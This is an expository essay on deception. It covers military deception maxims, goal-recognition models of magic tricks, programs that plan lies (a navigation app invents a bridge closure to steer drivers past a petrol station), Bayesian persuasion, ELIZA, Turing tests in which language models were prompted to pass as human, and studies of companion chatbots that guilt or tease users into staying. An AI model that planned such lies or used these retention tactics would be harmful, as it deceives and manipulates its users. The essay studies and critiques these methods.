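The deception theorist Barton Whaley held that strategic deception always combines hiding the real with showing the false. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) adds that hiding one thing also shows another, if only by implication. A person who hides coins in a jar shows visitors a house that appears to have no money in it. Colonel Doe's opponents hide their tanks and show him a wood that appears empty. In the invented warranty example, the assistant hides the 2% failure rate, and what it shows the customer looks like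 all she needs to know.

A planner chooses what to show the target based on what the target already believes. In 1981 a research team working for the Central Intelligence Agency drew up a list of maxims about deception, which the Marine Corps manual reprints. One of them, *Magruder's principle*, is that it is generally easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it.

One can see why from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

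$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Doe will hold his reserve only if he is at least 90% sure that no attack is coming, which is odds of 9 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 2.25 is enough if he starts out 80% sure (4 to 1), but he needs a ratio of 36 if he starts out 20% sure (1 to 4). An empty wood might provide a ratio of 2.25, but a ratio of 36 would take something like a stolen copy of the enemy's orders. The 1981 team warned that people examine such windfalls closely and often disbelieve them.

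A warranty seller usually starts on the easy side, if most buyers resemble the uninformed ones in Abito and Salant's experiment.

According to another maxim, *Jones' Lemma*, deception is harder when the target gets information through more channels. But within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. For example, a shop's assistant will find it hard to mislead a customer who reads independent reviews, but reviews written by the shop make its story more convincing.

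The 1981 team also thought it better to make a target more certain of one particular falsehood than to make him less certain of the truth. They made an exception for a target who already knows several pieces of the truth, because burying those pieces among wrong alternatives may then be more useful. The team drew on history, game theory and social science, so these are informed rules of thumb rather than measured effects.

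### How an audience reads a magician

A military planner has to guess how the target will interpret the evidence, but Masters and colleagues tried to calculate it, using stage magic as a guide. Every trick has a *method*, which is what the magician does to make it work, and an *effect*, which is what the audience believes has happened.

They started from *goal recognition*, a branch of AI in which a program watches someone's actions and infers what that person is trying to do. It compares costs. Let *c(g)* be the cost of the cheapest way to reach a goal *g*, and *c(g, o)* the cost of the cheapest way that includes the observed actions *o*. The difference is how far the person has gone out of their way if *g* is really their goal:

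$$d(g) = c(g, o) - c(g)$$

A woman who crosses the road towards a bakery has made no detour if she wants bread, but has made one if she wants the bank on her own side. The program turns these differences into probabilities:

$$P(g \mid o) \propto e^{-\beta\, d(g)} \times P(g)$$

Here *P(g)* is the probability of the goal before the program processed the actions, and *β* sets how heavily a detour counts against a goal.

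Programs of this kind usually take in everything they can see and forget nothing, so they model an audience poorly. Masters and colleagues therefore gave their simulated observer some human weaknesses. It notices only one event at a time, choosing the one with the best combination of conspicuousness and relevance to a goal it suspects. Its memories fade, and those that seemed irrelevant fade faster. It starts from its last conclusion when forming the next, and becomes more confident when its predictions come true.

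One of their examples is the Vanishing Ball. A magician twice tosses a ball in the air and catches it. The third time, he makes the same movement but keeps the ball in his hand. Most people who see the trick report that the ball left his hand and never came down.

At the third toss, two things happen at once: his arm swings upwards and his fingers stay closed. The swing is larger and fits the throw that the observer expects, so the observer takes in the swing. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that swinging the arm has a cost difference of 0 if he means to throw the ball and 1 if he means to keep it. With *β* at 1 and even odds to begin with, an observer who watches only his arm gets this from the first swing:

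$$P(\text{throw}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

If the observer carries each answer forward, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88 on the second swing and 0.95 on the third, whereas it would stay at 0.73 if they judged each swing afresh. The magician plans the trick in reverse. The ball will seem to vanish only if people believe he threw it, so he first throws it twice to convince them.

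Magicians also use *convincers*, brief glimpses of something that supports the false belief. In Dai Vernon's trick Triumph, the magician seems to shuffle face-up cards into face-down ones. He then cuts the pack a few times, letting the audience glimpse cards facing each way. At the end, all the cards except the spectator's chosen one face the same way. The glimpses work best when they look accidental, because the audience then treats them as independent evidence.

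Some tricks need no information about the particular spectator. In the "Princess" card trick, the magician shows five cards and asks someone to memorise one. He puts a card in his pocket, shows the remaining four, and the memorised card is missing. In the version that circulates by email, it's missing because none of the four was among the original five. Readers don't notice because they focused on only one card. A program can perform this trick without any input about which card the reader chose.

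Masters and colleagues tried their model on a game called MindTrails. One player lays red tokens to connect two points on a board, and the other tries to work out which two and block the connection. Once placed, the tokens lie face down, so the second player has to remember their colours. The first player also lays red tokens between the wrong points as a decoy. After two turns, an ordinary goal-recognition program gave the true pair the highest probability, 0.21. The observer with human weaknesses gave the decoy pair 0.30 and the true pair 0.16. These are illustrative calculations, not results from human players, but they show how someone can be wrong about a goal even when every clue was visible at some point.

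### Programs that plan deceptions

By the 1980s, AI researchers were working out how to plan deceptions backwards from the intended response. Taylor (1984), in *Intent to Deceive*, analysed a quarrel between a brother and sister, John and Mary, who want to watch different programmes on the same television. John has to stop Mary watching her programme so that he can watch his. She can't watch if she goes out, and she will go out for something more entertaining. So John mentions that he has seen several girls going to the theatre to see Robert Redford, and Mary leaves at once.

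Each step takes John's remark further from the television, which makes his purpose harder to spot. Taylor listed eight ways of moving from one goal to the next and five ways of making the resulting claim convincing, such as saying that other people believe it. Combining them gives 40 possible deceptions for any situation, though Taylor expected only a few to be acceptable in most cases.

Christian's 2004 master's thesis, *Strategic Deception in Agents*, described a working *deception planner*. The program takes the deceiver's hidden goals, a model of the target's goals and abilities, and the relevant facts about the world, and produces a set of statements, some true and some false. After hearing them, the target makes a plan to achieve her own goals, and carrying it out also achieves the deceiver's.

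Imagine a navigation app whose owner wants drivers to pass a certain petrol station. A driver wants to get home. The bridge takes 20 minutes, and the ring road, which passes the petrol station, takes 25. Christian's method would go like this:

1. The program searches for a route that gets the driver home and also takes her past the petrol station. It finds the ring road.
2. It looks for competing plans that are at least as good for her and don't serve the owner. It finds the bridge.
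3. It identifies a belief that the competing plan depends on, namely that the bridge is open, and tells her that the bridge is closed.
4. It checks that she won't discover the lie before she has passed the petrol station. If she could see traffic crossing the bridge on her way there, the program would need a different lie.

This program easily passes Ward and colleagues' test for intention, whatever one thinks about machine minds. If the ring road were the quicker route, there would be no competing plan, so the program would not mention the bridge.

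Christian's target believes what she hears. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver who can't be sure of this. The deceiver, an agent called Donald, uses theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, when answering questions from another agent, Ivan. Donald supposes that Ivan believes a particular answer and works out what Ivan would conclude from it, given everything else Ivan believes. If this is the conclusion Donald wants, Donald estimates the chance of success by multiplying the probability that Ivan will trust the answer by the probability that Donald's picture of Ivan's mind is right.

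For example, if those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the estimate is 0.56. That is enough for a "reckless" Donald, who needs only 0.25, but a "cautious" one needs 0.75, so he looks for a better answer and gives up on deception if he can't find one. Sarkadi and colleagues don't specify how to calculate the trust and the confidence, which would be the hard part with a real person.

Christian's driver gets home, so her goals and the app owner's are compatible, but in war the two sides' goals usually aren't. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest that the program first plan as if the enemy were cooperating, to work out what he could do to help. It then looks for beliefs that would lead a hostile enemy to do the same thing, and for weaknesses in his sensors or reasoning that could produce those beliefs. They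 hope such a program could find deceptions that no human expert had supplied. Their paper is a proposal and leaves automatic discovery of the weaknesses to future work.

Researchers have since applied belief planning to conversation. In *Playing Along* (2026), a defending system steers the beliefs of an attacker trying to extract information from it. The attacker's instructions warn it about decoy answers and giving away what it already knows, so each side models the other.

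### Repetition and urgency

A planner also needs to know what makes people in general easy to deceive. At a research workshop, specialists in fields from cybersecurity to marketing examined 21 factors that help to deceive people. Masters, Sarkadi and two co-authors describe the results in *Inside Deception*, a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Five of the factors mainly hide the truth and six mainly create false beliefs, which fits Whaley's division. The other ten, almost half the list, trigger quick, poorly considered action. This suggests that a deceiver can often get the target to act (the "do") with very little thought (the "think").

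The participants chose to focus on two factors. One was repetition, especially through several channels. Before the D-day landings of June 1944, the Allies wanted the German command to expect the landings in the wrong place. In Operation Fortitude they used dummy landing craft, fake radio messages and maps with false locations, and leaked false reports through diplomats and double agents. Each of these could look to the Germans like confirmation of the others.

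People tend to find a claim truer when they have heard it before, even if every repeat comes from the same source. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The second hearing makes the most difference, and each later one adds less. The participants proposed modelling belief as growing logarithmically with repeats from one source and linearly with the number of sources.

The other factor was urgency, which they treated together with scarcity. Of three models of time pressure in the literature, the one that best fitted a study of 197 people depends on the share of the necessary time that is missing:

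$$\text{time pressure} \propto \frac{T_{\text{required}} - T_{\text{available}}}{T_{\text{required}}}$$

A customer who needs 20 minutes to compare warranties but sees that the offer expires in 5 lacks three-quarters of the time she needs. With 15 minutes left, she would lack only a quarter. The effect depends on how much time she thinks she has, so an invented deadline works as well as a real one. The participants suggest using the same formula for scarcity, with quantities of goods in place of minutes.

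*Inside Deception* aims to defend against deception with a program that reacts to messages as a fallible person would and warns when it may be the victim. But a program that predicts when a person will be deceived would also be useful to someone trying to deceive them.

### Persuasion with nothing hidden

Most of these plans rely on the target being wrong about something, but Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) concluded in *Bayesian Persuasion* that it is possible to steer someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the other side is doing.

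In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, but in the model she convicts.) Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty. She would acquit everyone without further evidence and convict 30% after a perfect investigation.

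The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the result honestly. Suppose he designs an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so with probability *x* for an innocent one. When the judge hears "guilty", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{"guilty"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

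She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*x* to be no more than 0.3. The largest *x* that works is 3/7, and the share of defendants she then convicts is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

In a group of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get a "guilty" report, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She acquits the other 40, all of whom are innocent.

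No other investigation would get him more. A rational person's probabilities after seeing the evidence must average out to the probability she started with, because otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her and should have moved already. Here the average is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$$

If the judge convicts a share *q* of defendants, each with a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, those cases contribute at least 0.5*q* to the average probability of guilt. That average is 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6. The same argument caps *q* at twice the starting probability whenever that probability is below 0.5. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that above 0.5 the prosecutor has nothing to gain, because the judge would convict without an investigation.

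The prosecutor has produced the response he wanted without deceiving the judge, at least on the traditional definition. She thinks each of the 60 people she convicts has a 50% chance of being guilty, and half of them are. Thirty innocent people still go to prison, and the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70. Klenk would presumably call this manipulation, because the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions, not to give her reasons.

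The warranty shop could do something similar. Suppose its customers know that 2% of devices fail. They will pay £60 for a warranty only if the risk is at least 20%, the break-even point for a £300 repair, so none of them buys. The shop then offers a diagnostic check that flags every device that is going to fail and about 8% of the sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 devices, it flags 20 that will fail and about 80 that won't. One flagged device in five will fail, so those 100 customers buy.

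By the same averaging argument, no kind of message could sell warranties to more than 10% of such customers. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove generally that a sender does at least as well in their model as in any other form of communication with a rational receiver. If a real shop with these figures sold warranties to half its customers, some customers would have to be misjudging the risk or buying for another reason, such as peace of mind.

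### Where real observers depart from the model

The judge knows how the investigation works. In a review of later research, Kamenica (2019) confirms the standard assumption that receivers understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. A chatbot's users, however, usually don't know its instructions or what its training rewarded. If the judge mistakenly thought that the investigation never flagged an innocent person, the same report from the prosecutor would lead her to convict the same 60 defendants, but she would be certain that all of them were guilty and would be wrong about 30.

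The prosecutor also has to stick to his design. If he could change the report after seeing the result, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that, for all but unusual preferences, a sender gains from being able to commit exactly when his best design involves chance, as the prosecutor's does when it flags some innocent people and not others.

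Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more common than it sounds. American prosecutors, for instance, must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) applies their model to traffic that mixes human drivers with automated vehicles. A vehicle manufacturer could perhaps fix and publish a signalling rule, but an ordinary sales chatbot has made no such commitment.

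The "design" of a conversation is even harder to define. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) puts the prosecutor's problem into ordinary language, so he chooses which evidence to present instead of setting a probability. He lets clearly innocent defendants go and presses for conviction when the evidence is ambiguous. The judge can't tell when he is being fully open, but finds it best to trust every charge he brings. A real judge would need to see many cases to learn this, but a customer may buy only one warranty, which is too few to learn from.

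The model also assumes that both sides start with the same correct probability. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, though the judge does. When the receivers are consumers, they are more likely than the sender to have the wrong probability. Suppose the warranty customers think that 10% of devices fail, when the true figure is 2%. The shop's check could then flag 44% of the sound devices and still raise a customer's estimate to 20%. The shop would sell warranties to 46% of customers instead of 10%, while reporting every result honestly.

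People also weigh errors differently. Robertson gives the judge *loss aversion*, so that a wrongful conviction hurts her more than a correct verdict pleases her. If it hurts twice as much, and wrongly acquitting someone doesn't hurt her, she convicts only at a probability of 0.75 or more. The prosecutor's best conviction rate falls to 0.3/0.75, or 40%. He also has to know how loss-averse she is, because if he uses the original design, which raises her estimate to exactly 0.5, she convicts nobody.

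The design is fragile because it makes the judge just confident enough to convict. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post relating the model to persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli adds that listing every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most real cases. A designer who doesn't know the starting beliefs, the threshold or even the full list of possibilities can't calculate the best message, but can still try several and count the responses.

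## Why do people respond to a machine's performance when they know it is a machine?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, and his evidence still sways her. People have reported feeling flattered, guilty or understood in response to computer programs since the 1960s, when the programs were extremely simple. This may seem more surprising than the judge's response, because someone who is sure that nobody is there has no obvious reason to have such feelings.

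### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA in a 1966 article. A person typed a sentence and ELIZA typed a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. To produce a reply, the program

1. searched the sentence for keywords on a list and picked the one with the highest rank;
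2. used a template attached to that keyword to cut the sentence into pieces; and
3. fitted some of the pieces into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your" and so on.

If it found no keyword, it typed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the person had typed earlier.

One of Weizenbaum's examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA's template matches "you", then any words, then "me". The program puts the words in between, here just "hate", into a question: "What makes you think I hate you?" It would do the same with a nonsense verb, answering "It seems that you frobnicate me" with "What makes you think I frobnicate you?"

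Much of the program's effect came from its role as a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users who make the same assumption about the program supply the intelligence it lacks.

In the 1966 article, Weizenbaum wrote that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. He also expected a program to stop seeming magical once someone explained in plain language how it worked. But ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he reported that people who knew very well that they were talking to a machine soon forgot that fact, asked to be alone with the machine, and insisted that it understood them even after he had explained the program.

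Weizenbaum published ELIZA's script, so the program is well documented, but the evidence about its users is much weaker. He didn't report how many people insisted that ELIZA understood them, and he had no comparison group. In the most famous story, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her request shows that she wanted privacy, but she might have wanted it just as much while writing a diary, so it is weak evidence of what she thought ELIZA was.

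### Habits learned from people

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics to other things. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite a theory that gives three causes. Roughly, people anthropomorphize when what they know about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to explain or predict what a thing will do, and when they want company. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, movement alone was enough to make people see agency in objects that looked nothing like humans.

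In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people also apply social rules to computers, an idea known as "computers are social actors". In one of the best-known experiments, by Nass and two co-authors, participants worked with a computer and then rated how well it had done. They gave it better marks when they entered the rating on that same computer than when they used a second computer or a paper questionnaire. People are polite to each other in the same way, because it's awkward to criticise someone to their face. On this account, participants didn't need to think that a computer has feelings, because they were following a habit without stopping to ask whether it applied.

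The effect may not be permanent, however. In 2023 the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer politely. Heyselaar suggested that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. If so, the response to chatbots could fade too, although a chatbot gives far more social cues than a 1990s desktop computer did.

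People still respond socially to robots that talk. Babel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. Sometimes it told them that its vision system had counted the beans, and sometimes that it would be happy if they used its guess. The appeal to its happiness influenced people significantly more, although a robot's happiness has no bearing on the number of beans.

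Some philosophers doubt that these responses depend on a belief that the machine has feelings. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* discusses Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel's view that emotional cues trigger immediate reactions that help two parties coordinate and don't depend on any theory about what the other is feeling. A person can flinch at a film monster while knowing it is a man in a suit. On this view, telling someone that a chatbot has no feelings corrects a belief that may never have caused the reaction.

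### Turing's game

The imitation game, by contrast, depends entirely on what the observer believes. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. It began as a game for people, as *Who are you?* (2026) describes. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who pretends to be her. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This prediction was separate from the game, though people often treat the figure as the pass mark.

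The game tests a performance only by whether it produces the target response, the verdict "human". *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Participants judged OpenAI's model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. This design makes it fairly easy for a machine to be judged human, since a trusting participant can call every partner human.

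Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, in which the interrogator talks to both a human and a machine and has to decide which is the human. They reported the results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages.

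The AI witnesses were ELIZA and three language models. Every language model had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background information such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B also had instructions to adopt the *persona* of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% if interrogators were guessing.

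| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans it competed against when it used the persona, but it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group without it.

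Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 and LLaMa instead. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models passed as human in the longer conversations too.

A program can get an emotional response from people even if it usually fails to seem human. Weizenbaum's users confided in ELIZA, yet most modern interrogators who compare it with a real person can tell which is the program.

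### What the persona changed

GPT-4.5 had the same vocabulary, reasoning ability and goal of passing as human in both conditions, but only one gave it a persona to play. The difference between 36% and 73% therefore shows that the model was able to act the part but didn't come up with it unaided. Benjamin Bergen draws much the same conclusion in UC San Diego's account, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take.

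Jones and Bergen chose the persona themselves after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, where this prompt did best. The 73% therefore reflects their choice of prompt as well as the model's ability. The 36% shouldn't be read as the limit of what the model could do alone, since it comes from only one set of plain instructions.

In a later experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 do the director's job in a three-party test in Finnish. They gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write a prompt for the role. They used this prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They had predicted that the model would fail, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs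 a good deal from the written language.

The model passed the test. Of the 36 judges who questioned both respondents, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. This suggests that a newer model can write the role it plays, but there was no condition without the prompt, so we can't tell how much the prompt helped. With only 36 judges, the usual 95% margin is also wide enough that Finnish judges might pick the human nearly two times in three.

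The judges gave a reason for each of their 178 round-by-round judgments, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted these reasons into types. About a third of the judgments relied on language, especially colloquial words, and these were wrong more often than right. One judge was persuaded by a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Judges who probed for the known weaknesses of language models did better, though the evidence for this is borderline.

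Jones and Bergen saw something similar in English. Interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk about topics such as jobs and daily activities. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few people tried this. The persona supplied slang, and a planner working backwards from the verdicts would conclude that slang and typos matter more than correct answers because observers pay more attention to style.

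A good performance for one audience may fail with another. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear.

### Is it deception if the user knows?

An interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human has a false belief, so on most accounts she has been deceived. It is harder to say whether users of Replika, an AI companion app, are deceived. Natale (2024) notes in *Digital media and the banalization of deception* that they can become strongly attached to the chatbot while well aware that it is software. If they are deceived, it must be about something other than whether they are talking to a machine.

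Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads people about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In *superficial state deception*, the robot appears to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection. In *hidden state deception*, the robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. For example, it might turn its eyes away from someone who is undressing while a hidden camera keeps recording.

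Most of the worry about companions concerns apparent affection. Babel and colleagues sort systems into four levels by how much humanity they claim:

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that calls itself "just a robot" |
| 2 | Goals and intentions of its own, without correction | A fitness coach that types "I believe in you!" |
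| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | A companion that claims to miss its user |

They think Level 1 should be the standard for most uses, and Level 3 is acceptable only in rare cases, such as talking someone out of suicide. Users should give informed consent at every level.

The levels depend on the system's claims, and a single sentence can change them. A vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" jumps from Level 0 to Level 3, and drops back to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and can't love anything. This makes the framework easy for designers to apply but less useful for predicting how people will respond, because their responses needn't follow the system's claims. Weizenbaum's explanations should have made ELIZA something like a Level 1 system, but by his account they didn't help much. The framework is also inconsistent, because Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate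 act but count humanlike design as deception even when the designer didn't intend to deceive.

Danaher denies that apparent affection is normally deceptive. Nobody can look into another mind, so a person who wants to know whether her partner loves her has to go by how the partner behaves. Danaher argues that the same standard should apply to robots. If a robot consistently behaves in all the ways a loving companion would, people are justified in treating its love as real, whatever it is made of. He is describing what counts as evidence of love, and doesn't claim that love is only behaviour. People can also still be wrong about a robot. Painted eyes don't show that it can see, and a robot that professes affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend.

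The argument works less well for a language model than for a robot that shares someone's life. Loving words are good evidence of love in a person partly because there is usually no better explanation for them. GPT-4.5 behaved like an introverted young person because of a paragraph of instructions, and a different paragraph would have made it behave like someone else. Danaher could reply that this inconsistency should make people doubt the model. But each user sees only one persona, so its behaviour may look consistent to her.

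Danaher is far more troubled by hidden state deception, which he describes as betrayal. He takes the idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, like that between a buyer and a seller, from "thick" ones, like friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Companies market companion robots as friends, so Danaher thinks those duties should apply. A companion that secretly works against its user's interests wrongs the user in a way that an ordinary data-collecting website doesn't. Constant bad advice from a companion about the outside world could also amount to betrayal. Danaher finds it ironic that only someone who accepts that a robot's friendship can be real can say that the robot has betrayed it.

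### The user's part in the illusion

Natale approaches the question through media, using the term *banal deception* for illusions that are so much a part of how a medium works that people stop noticing them. Film viewers enjoy seeing still pictures appear to move, even though they know how it is done. A voice assistant has a name and a voice, and its users imagine the rest of the character. ChatGPT displays its replies word by word, as if someone were typing. This encourages people to treat the program as a person without claiming that it is one.

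Users therefore take part in the deception and often benefit from it. For instance, a familiar voice makes a device easier to live with. Natale doesn't conclude that the deception is harmless. A social media "like" button feels pleasant but also makes it harder for people to leave. An illusion is also difficult to challenge when nobody notices it. He also thinks it is often impossible to trace such features to anyone's intention, because companies rarely disclose how they made design decisions.

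The concept's weakness is its breadth. It covers cinema, telephone calls and MP3 files, which leave out sounds people can't hear. Listening to an MP3 creates no false belief that matters, so grouping it with a chatbot's apparent sympathy seems odd. But the breadth helps explain how people can respond without being fooled, since they have had a lot of practice at enjoying illusions they could see through if they tried.

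Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, explores whether such cases could be described without the word "deception". He compares designers to stage magicians. Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer, made the same comparison in 1993. Tognazzini held that a trick involves two realities, the magician's and the spectators', and that designers should be honest about this. Coeckelbergh objects to treating one of these as real and the other as a mere illusion. He prefers to describe such cases as performances that the designer, the user and the machine create together. In his view, designers are then responsible for the role they offer the user, and users share responsibility for how they play it.

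This fits Weizenbaum's patient, who supplied a reason for the remark about boats. It fits less well when only one side understands the performance. A theatre audience has chosen to be tricked and knows roughly when the trick will end, but a lonely person chatting to a companion app may not know that the company earns more the longer she stays. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that some people have more power than others to deceive or to make others perform.

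The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey focus on how deception affects the person deceived. As Coeckelbergh reports, they argued in 2010 that deception isn't harmful in itself, since a puppeteer also creates an illusion. It becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship with a robot nanny, or leads the parents to overestimate what the nanny can do. In a 2021 article they added that neither the deception nor the harm depends on intent, because a robot's appearance can create false beliefs that its makers never wanted. Tarsney's approach is similar, but the Sharkeys judge a deception by the harm it does, while Tarsney compares a person's beliefs with those she would endorse if well informed.

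### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps are a good test of these ideas because many earn more when users stay longer, and some users announce that they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for farewells such as "goodbye" or "gtg". They found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. Users don't have to say goodbye to a program, but those who do give it a clear signal that they are about to leave.

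The researchers then collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps to see how they responded when a user said goodbye. The language model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, which ran for four exchanges of messages before the farewell. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints that the chatbot would suffer, or role-played attempts to hold the user back.

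They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to about 31%, but its result matters more than either average because it shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave.

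De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants knew that Jessie was an AI. At the end, each sent a ready-made farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
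|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint produced more than 15 times as many messages as the neutral reply, but the ratio is so large because almost nobody answered a plain goodbye. The hint gained about three messages and 80 seconds. Some of the extra messages were people repeating that they were leaving, which happened in 75.4% of the 250 conversations the researchers read in which the participant had written back.

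The same 250 conversations contain some of the best evidence that people stay polite with a machine. Participants replied politely in 42.8% of them. Among those who wrote back after Jessie had "grabbed" them by the arm, 43.5% were still polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening. Others told Jessie that it was creepy or asked whether it was threatening them.

Participants also rated how they had felt, and De Freitas and colleagues tested which feelings could explain the extra messages. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger contributed to the number of messages after all five manipulative replies, presumably because people wrote back to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. So the pleas designed to make people feel guilty kept them a little longer, but apparently not through guilt. Guilt might matter more in a relationship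 of several months than in one of 15 minutes.

In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. Participants who received it were more curious than the others but didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more.

These results count against the idea that people respond only because they have forgotten they are talking to a machine. People can be curious about an unfinished remark without believing anything about who made it. The plea that Jessie exists only for the user clearly belongs at Level 3 in Babel and colleagues' framework, yet it kept people for less than half as long as the hint, which implies very little humanity. Judging a performance by how much humanity it suggests would therefore miss the most effective tactic in the experiment.

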